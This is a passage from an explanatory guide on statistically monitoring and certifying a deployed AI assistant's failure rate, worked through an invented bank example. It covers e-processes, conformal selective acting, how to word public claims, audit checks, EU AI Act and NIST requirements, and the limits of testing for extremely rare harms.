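In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) found the same thing in simulations of model monitoring. An ordinary confidence bound stayed within its 10% error rate when they checked it once, but soon exceeded that rate when they rechecked it as data arrived. Dividing the permitted error among the checks restored the guarantee but made the test much less sensitive.

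Fixing the number of labels in advance may waste some or leave too few for conclusive evidence, because nobody knows beforehand how many a decision will need (*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, 2026).

### E-processes

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that the bank can check as often as it likes. It works like a gambler's capital. The bank starts with an imaginary $1 and bets, one labelled answer at a time, against the claim that the failure rate is at most 2%. After each label it multiplies its capital by

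1 + b × (loss − 0.02)

where the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and b is the size of the bet. If the claim is true, this factor averages at most 1, so the game never favours the bank. A large capital is therefore evidence that the claim is false.

If the bank suspects that the failure rate has doubled to 4%, the best bet is b ≈ 1.02. Each failure then doubles the capital, and each sound answer shrinks it by about 2%. Five failures among the first 27 labels would bring the capital to just over $20.

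Ville's inequality limits how often this happens by luck. According to *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026), the chance of the capital ever exceeding 1/α is at most α, "no matter how long we continue the game". Here α is the false-alarm rate, not the failure tolerance. The same reasoning applies to many gamblers who each start with $1 and stop if they reach $20. If the game doesn't favour them, their average holding can't rise above $1, so at most one in 20 can ever reach $20. If the bank raises an alarm at $20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however many times it checks.

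At a true failure rate of 4%, the logarithm of the capital grows by about 0.0079 per label on average. Reaching $20 takes about

ln(20) / 0.0079 ≈ 380 labels

or slightly more, because the last failure usually carries the capital past the line. An unlucky run can take twice as long. The average still compares well with the fixed sample of 500, and a severe fault would show up much sooner.

The bank loses money while the assistant is doing well, which delays the alarm if the assistant later gets worse. After 500 labels at a failure rate of 1.3%, it would typically have about a third of a cent left. If the rate then rose to 4%, reaching $20 would take about 1,100 labels. The bank could top its capital up to $1 whenever it falls below that, but this weakens the guarantee. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) proves that if such a monitor raises an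 alarm at $A, the chance of a false alarm within the first m labels is at most m/A, and the average time to a false alarm is at least A labels. For an average of at least 1,000 labels, a month's worth at its 5% audit rate, the bank would set the alarm line at $1,000 and need about 870 labels to catch a doubling of the failure rate.

The bank could use fewer labels by setting an end date for monitoring in advance. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a test with a fixed end date can use a lower alarm threshold, though the false-alarm guarantee may fail if monitoring continues past that date.

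### Where to spend the labels

Collecting 870 labels takes 26 days at a 5% audit rate, but only 1.3 days if reviewers label every answer. It therefore makes sense to label few answers while things seem normal and many as soon as something looks wrong.

Cao's monitor uses changes in the incoming requests, which it can detect without labels, to decide when to label intensively. The alarm depends only on labels, because a change in requests may be harmless. One test applied a model trained on Californian census data to two other places with similarly large input shifts. Its error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

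When harmful changes also altered the inputs, monitors that relied on past labels alone took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as Cao's to raise an alarm. But when errors rose and inputs stayed the same, the input-based monitor often missed the change. In the hardest setting, it missed all 500 cases within 200,000 rounds, while a label-based monitor missed two and a combination of the two missed 49. The input trigger also led to many label requests after harmless changes, and in the Washington test it triggered requests for almost every label. A surge of tax questions could use up the reviewers' time in a few days, so the bank should cap the extra labelling and always keep some random audits running.

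Monitoring each topic separately can also help detect declines in quality. *Who Drifted* (2026) runs a cheap judge on every output and an expensive one on a sample, with an e-process for each topic and quality measure. A single monitor for all topics never detected a mild decline, even when the expensive judge checked 30% of outputs, but the per-topic monitor detected it with the same number of checks.

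### Conformal Selective Acting

With an alarm, the threshold is presumed safe until evidence shows otherwise. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) instead requires evidence that a threshold is safe before the system uses it to release answers.

In a hypothetical example, a regional hospital runs a clinical question-answering model and updates it every week on its own records. Under its contract, at most 5% of released answers may fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and cited guidelines. The limit applies continuously to this hospital alone, so a good average across hospitals or over a quarter doesn't satisfy it. Because the model keeps changing, old calibration cases aren't exchangeable with new ones.

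The method works as follows:

1. List 15 candidate thresholds and give each an imaginary $1.
2. Run the automatic check, called the verifier, on every new answer, including those the hospital withholds.
3. Update the capital of each threshold that would have released the answer. A sound answer raises it and a failure lowers it.
4. Certify a threshold when its capital reaches $300. This high line, which follows from the paper's default settings, allows for testing 15 thresholds at once.
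5. Release answers at the highest certified threshold, or release nothing if there isn't one.

Khosravi and Huo counted a violation whenever the running failure rate among released answers went above the tolerance.

| Test | Streams | Violations | Answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded answers from eight benchmarks | 480 | 0 | 29% to 72%, at one chosen tolerance per benchmark |
| Five pairs of a benchmark and a model, with the model updated during the test | 100 | 0 | At least half, at one chosen tolerance per pair |
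| Sixteen deliberately difficult orderings | 160 | 0 | None in 9 of the 16 |

On the recorded answers, ordinary conformal risk control also had no violations, but at the chosen tolerances it released nothing on six of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive conformal inference, which controls only a long-run average, exceeded the tolerance in every run at those settings.

These results are good but fall far short of the bank's requirements. The chosen tolerances were 5% to 25% for the recorded answers and 15% to 40% for the updated models. The 100 streams in the second test are also reshuffled versions of only five generated ones. The paper says its method released answers in every setting, but its own results show that it released none for the difficult orderings. That was safe, but it would have left a hospital without an assistant.

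The guarantee is also limited to failures that the verifier detects, and the main experiments used verifiers that always gave the same verdict on the same answer. Few such checks exist for free-form answers about a bank account. If people do the checking, they can label a random sample, but certification slows down in proportion. In a test with a 40% tolerance, checking a tenth of the answers raised the average time to the first certification from 70 rounds to 705. The running failure rate also exceeded the tolerance in six of 20 runs, compared with one of 20 when the verifier checked every answer.

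The method also assumes that the failure rate among released answers never falls as the threshold rises, so the risk score has to rank answers reasonably well, and that a certified threshold stays safe. The basic version never withdraws a certificate, so the old threshold remains in use even if an update makes the model worse. Another version restarts at fixed intervals, and each restart takes roughly 100 to 400 rounds.

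Even when these assumptions hold, the proven limit is α plus an allowance that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of released answers. Some allowance is unavoidable, because if the first released answer is wrong, the running failure rate is 100%. The paper doesn't state the constants in its formula. If the main constant were 1, the allowance would be at least 6.6 percentage points after 1,000 answers and 1.5 points after 20,000. For the hospital's 5% contract, the proven limit after the first 1,000 answers would then be at least 11.6%.

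Certification may also be very slow at low tolerances. Under the betting rule as printed, certifying even a threshold that never released a failure would take about 2,060 verified answers at a tolerance of 5%, and about 13,700 at 2%. The mathematics benchmark the researchers ran at 5% had only 1,055 questions, so they probably reused questions or placed larger bets than the formula gives. At 0.1%, certification would take more than five million refunds. With the largest bet the algorithm allows, it would still take about 11,400 refunds without a single failure, which is nearly three months' worth.

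### When the budget and the calibration disagree

A budget limits the number of failures that actually happen in a period, while conformal calibration limits the expected failure rate, so the bank can meet either limit and miss the other.

| Month (invented example) | Failure rate while running | Failures | Budget | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds rise from 4,000 to 6,000 | 0.1% | About 6 | Missed (4) | Met |
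| Account questions fall from 20,000 to 10,000 | 3.5% | 350 | Met (400) | Missed |
| Account answers get worse, and staff take over after nine days | 4% | 240 | Met (400) | Missed |

In the first month the threshold keeps the failure rate within its target, but refund volume rises, so the same rate produces more errors. The refund budget came from a $2,000 cap on losses and shouldn't grow with volume, so the bank needs a lower failure rate to stay within it.

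In the second month, by contrast, the assistant fails far more often than the staff it replaced, but a fixed budget of 400 hides this because there are fewer questions. The account tolerance came from the staff's failure rate, so here the budget should shrink with volume, to 200.

The threshold has failed by the third month, but under the policy staff find the problem through audits and take over before the budget runs out. With calibration alone, the failures would have continued.

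Chance can also put a month over budget when the threshold is sound, or keep it within budget when the threshold has failed. Refunds that fail at a rate of exactly 0.1% still go over budget in about 37% of months, and at double that rate they would stay within budget in about 10%. One month's count of failed refunds is therefore weak evidence about the threshold, although it records the harm exactly. Going over budget should trigger the policy's protective steps immediately. Before concluding that the threshold has failed, the bank should look for an e-process alarm or one of the changes that void a threshold outright.

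## Stating and auditing the claim

The bank now has a threshold for account answers and a policy for months with too many failures. It still has to tell its board, regulator and customers what failure rate the evidence supports.

### A claim the bank can defend

In the invented example, the bank could publish this statement for its 2% tier:

> From December 1, 2026 to January 31, 2027, our assistant will give an unsupported answer to at most 2% of the questions that logged-in customers ask about their own accounts. An answer is unsupported if it contains any statement that the account records and our published terms don't back. The 2% is a long-run rate across all these questions, including the roughly 24% that the assistant passes to staff. Among the questions it answers itself, the rate could be as high as 2.6%. The claim covers model version 4.2 with prompt 17 and a threshold of 0.30.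 We tested this setup on 999 questions from separate conversations, drawn at random from October's traffic. Two reviewers labelled each answer, and a third settled disagreements. Our method meets the 2% limit for at least 95% of the samples we might have drawn, provided that customers keep asking similar questions. The claim ends early if we change the model, prompt, search system, risk score or published terms, if we add a product or language, or if our audits raise an alarm.

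The 2.6% is the 2% limit divided by 76%, the share of questions that the assistant answers. Without that figure, a customer would probably assume that the 2% applied to the answers people receive. The claim ends in January so that it doesn't cover tax time, when the mix of questions changes.

Shortening the claim to "98% safe", as a marketing department might, would change its meaning, because the bank measured unsupported statements, not safety. A fully supported answer can still leave out a closing fee or repeat an outdated record. Readers may also assume that the figure covers refunds, which have their own tier. And the 98% includes every question that the assistant passed to staff.

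"Guaranteed for every user" is inaccurate because the limit applies to the average over all questions, not to each user. If a group of customers asks 1% of the questions, every answer they get could be unsupported, and the bank would have used only half its tolerance. "Guaranteed" is also too strong because the method may set too high a threshold for 5% of samples.

The claim "certified after the update" is wrong if the labels are for the old version's answers, even when the threshold still sends 24% of questions to staff. The bank could reuse its 999 questions if they still resemble current traffic and nobody tuned the update on them, but reviewers would have to label the new version's answers. "Certified" also suggests that an outside body checked the result.

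### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor should start with the calibration data, because if the team tuned its system on those cases, the later calculations prove little.

| Check, in order | Evidence to request | Finding that would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independence of the calibration data | The sampling code, the date the team froze the model and risk score, and the access log for the labelled cases | Someone adjusted the risk score after seeing the labels |
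| 2. Label quality | The written rules, each reviewer's original labels, and the version of the evidence they used | A second review finds failures that the first one missed |
| 3. Sample size | The list of cases with conversation numbers, and the calculation of how many failures may pass | The team counted several answers from one conversation as independent |
| 4. Selection of thresholds | The dated approval of the tolerance, and a list of every threshold and version tested | The team tried many versions and reported only the best |
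| 5. Results by tier | Questions, referrals, released answers and failures for each tier and language | The tiers don't add up to the total in the server logs |
| 6. What happened when the budget ran out | Alerts, decisions and exceptions with their times, and a log of what the assistant released afterwards | The assistant kept answering after the policy required it to stop |

The second check could easily overturn the bank's claim. At a threshold of 0.30, the assistant released 760 of the calibration answers, and reviewers marked 12 as failures, the most the claim allows at 95% confidence. One missed failure among the other 748 would invalidate the claim. Rechecking a random 200 of those wouldn't be enough, because even if the auditor found no missed failures, there could plausibly be up to nine among the rest. The auditor should therefore have new reviewers label all 760 without seeing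 the first labels. If they find a few more failures, the bank can fall back to a threshold of 0.20, which allows up to seven more.

For the fourth check, the auditor shouldn't rely on the team's own list of test runs, because computing bills and evaluation logs may show runs that the list leaves out.

A clean record can also be a warning sign. If refunds failed at exactly 0.1%, the chance of going a whole year without reaching the monthly limit of four would be less than one in 20,000. A bank that reports such a year either has a failure rate well below 0.1% or isn't finding its failures. The auditor can tell which by checking a sample of refunds that nobody complained about. If the budget has never run out, the auditor can ask for a drill to see whether staff can stop the assistant.

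The auditor may also want to test the claim on new questions, but a small sample can mislead. Suppose the true failure rate is 1.2%, well within the 2% limit. A new sample of 500 questions supports the claim at 95% confidence only if it contains four or fewer failures, which would happen about 28% of the time. Failing to confirm the claim is therefore weak evidence against it, though sixteen or more failures would be good evidence.

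### What the EU AI Act and NIST require

The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on risk management, which applies to providers of high-risk systems. Providers must reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". They must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A tolerance and a calibration plan that the bank approved in advance would fit that description well.

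The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out a duty to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to declare that level and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage of the act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that providers should communicate this information without "misunderstandings or misleading statements". A claim of "98% safe" would be hard to defend by that standard.

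Neither article sets a numerical rate, and neither applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030.

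The uses in the first group include employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is among them, but answering account questions and issuing refunds probably aren't. The bank may therefore never have to comply with the two articles for this assistant, though they are still a sensible outline for its paperwork. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that providers of high-risk systems must also have a plan for monitoring those systems after release, and that the Commission must publish a template by September 2, 2027.

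How strict a standard "acceptable" sets depends on how courts and regulators interpret the word. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects it to an older principle in safety law, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Under that reading, meeting a 2% tolerance wouldn't be enough if the bank could cheaply get to 1%. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software's reliability helps show that a system meets this principle. Ashmore thinks measurement is possible only in some cases, and warns that where it is possible, a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

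The same problem affects compliance checklists. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the system's accuracy, error rates and limits are documented. The bank could answer yes even if the 2% it documented was badly calibrated.

In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", as its chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) states. NIST says organisations should follow their sector's rules and, where none exist, define a reasonable tolerance themselves. It also asks them to document the remaining risk, and to stop deployment when severe harm is occurring or imminent. NIST is revising the framework.

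NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. The definition fits poorly when other people bear the risk, and NIST notes that the remaining risk falls directly on users and affected communities. A bank could follow NIST's framework with a tolerance of 2% or 20%, so citing the framework doesn't justify either number.

### Harms too rare to test for

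The bank can support its claim with 999 labelled cases because 2% is a fairly high failure rate. Some harms are so grave that the tolerable rate is millions of times lower. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test such a system. They considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. On average, it would run for

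10 hours / 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours

before its first failure. Testing more copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough.

| Copies under test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would also give only a rough estimate of the rate, so a proper test would take longer still.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester can conclude from seeing no failures at all. For someone with no prior opinion about the software, they derive

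chance of running another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of hours it has already run without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either, because the common ones appear first. In one military-style command system, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long.

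Such strict requirements can be reasonable. At a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and the software is only one of many critical systems.

Suppose the bank wanted to show that its assistant would reveal one customer's data to another at most once in ten years. At 54,000 events a month, ten years is about 6.5 million events. By the rule of three, the bank would need about 19.4 million events without a leak, or 30 years of traffic. It could generate test questions much faster by running many copies of the assistant, but somebody would have to check the answers, which at a minute each would take about 180 years of full-time work.

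In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini concluded that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible for some systems. The limit is then whether the tester can trust the program that checks each result. An AI judge that misses one leak in five would limit testing in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini also explained that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence, correcting a common misreading that their earlier paper set a fixed limit.

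One response is to look for evidence in the design. NASA researchers concluded that if testing can't establish such low rates, developers should use the most rigorous methods available, including mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that engineers have to plan for such proofs when they design a system, because proofs are practical only for some designs. For example, the program that controls which records a large language model can read may be small enough to verify, even though nobody can prove that the model itself will never reveal a secret.

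Design evidence has limits too. A proof applies to a formal description, which may not match the real system. A good record with earlier products is also weaker evidence than developers tend to think. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a method that has worked ten times out of ten has an 11/12 chance of working next time, and so about an 8% chance of failing.

A second response is to add independent safeguards, so that no single part has to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant has to get the rest of its safety from separate mechanisms.

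Suppose the bank's assistant asks for the wrong customer's record once in 10,000 events, and the permission check wrongly allows one in 10,000 such requests. If these failures are independent, a leak happens once in 100 million events, or about once in 150 years. The bank can test each part separately with about 30,000 failure-free cases. But if both parts take the customer's identity from the same faulty field, they fail together, and the bank has about 65 leaks a year.

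Butler and Finelli show that testing can't establish this independence at very low rates. In their example, three versions of a program vote on each output, and each version fails once in a million runs. The system has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour if the failures are independent, but the chance could be as high as 1% if they aren't. Independence often fails in practice. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence predicts. The bank therefore has to look for shared causes in the design, for instance by making sure the permission check takes the customer's identity from the login and never from the model.

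A limit on damage doesn't require an estimate of the failure rate. If ordinary software caps automatic refunds at $50,000 a day, the bank can't pay out more than that in bad refunds, even if every one is wrong. This depends on the cap working, which the bank can test directly. A refund cap doesn't limit the harm from leaks, because a single disclosure may be serious.

The bank can therefore publish a measured rate for account answers. For leaks, it should describe the barriers, the tests of each one and the reasons for thinking that they fail separately. It shouldn't publish a probability it can't support.

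### A formal guarantee on a poor proxy

A theorem can make a weak measurement look authoritative. Reviewers compare answers with records because that is practical, but the bank's customers care whether an answer loses them money or wastes their time. Once the bank attaches "95% confidence" to the count, people may stop asking whether the bank counted the right thing. NIST warns that risk measures can be oversimplified or gamed, and that people may rely on them in unexpected ways.

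Safety engineers have had a similar argument for decades. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, calling them a waste of resources and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its strictest level, SIL 4, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

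Littlewood and Strigini reply that the critics' preferred methods also need evidence. Engineers who think their practices make accidents rarer than another group's are already making a claim about frequency. In Littlewood and Strigini's view, one advantage of using probabilities is that a calculation can show how little anyone knows about a system before deployment. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) likewise argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that safety claims are rarely certain, so engineers should also treat their confidence in a claim formally.

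The bank can do this by putting a number on its doubts. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious method, which is to assume that the system always fails if an assumption is false. If q is the chance that some assumption behind the calibration is false, then

failure rate ≤ (1 − q) × α + q

In the worst case, a 1% doubt raises the bank's 2% to about 3%, which is still a useful limit. For refunds, it raises 0.1% to 1.1%, 11 times the tolerance. At low tolerances, the result depends more on the assumptions than on the calibration. The objection would therefore be fair if the bank advertised its 0.1% as a mathematical guarantee.

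Stating the assumptions lets outsiders check some of them, including whether unsupported claims are a good proxy for harm. Suppose the bank upholds 60 complaints about account answers in a quarter, and reviewers find that only 25 of those answers contained an unsupported claim. The other 35 left something out, relied on an outdated record or misunderstood the question. The bank's failure rate would then exclude more than half of the answers behind upheld complaints, however carefully the bank had calibrated the threshold. The bank should widen its definition of failure and calibrate again.

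That reply works only if somebody makes the comparison. Auditors can make it if the bank gives them the complaints and the labels, but a customer who sees only "2%" can't. The bank should publish the whole claim wherever it publishes the number, along with the share of upheld complaints that meet its definition of failure.
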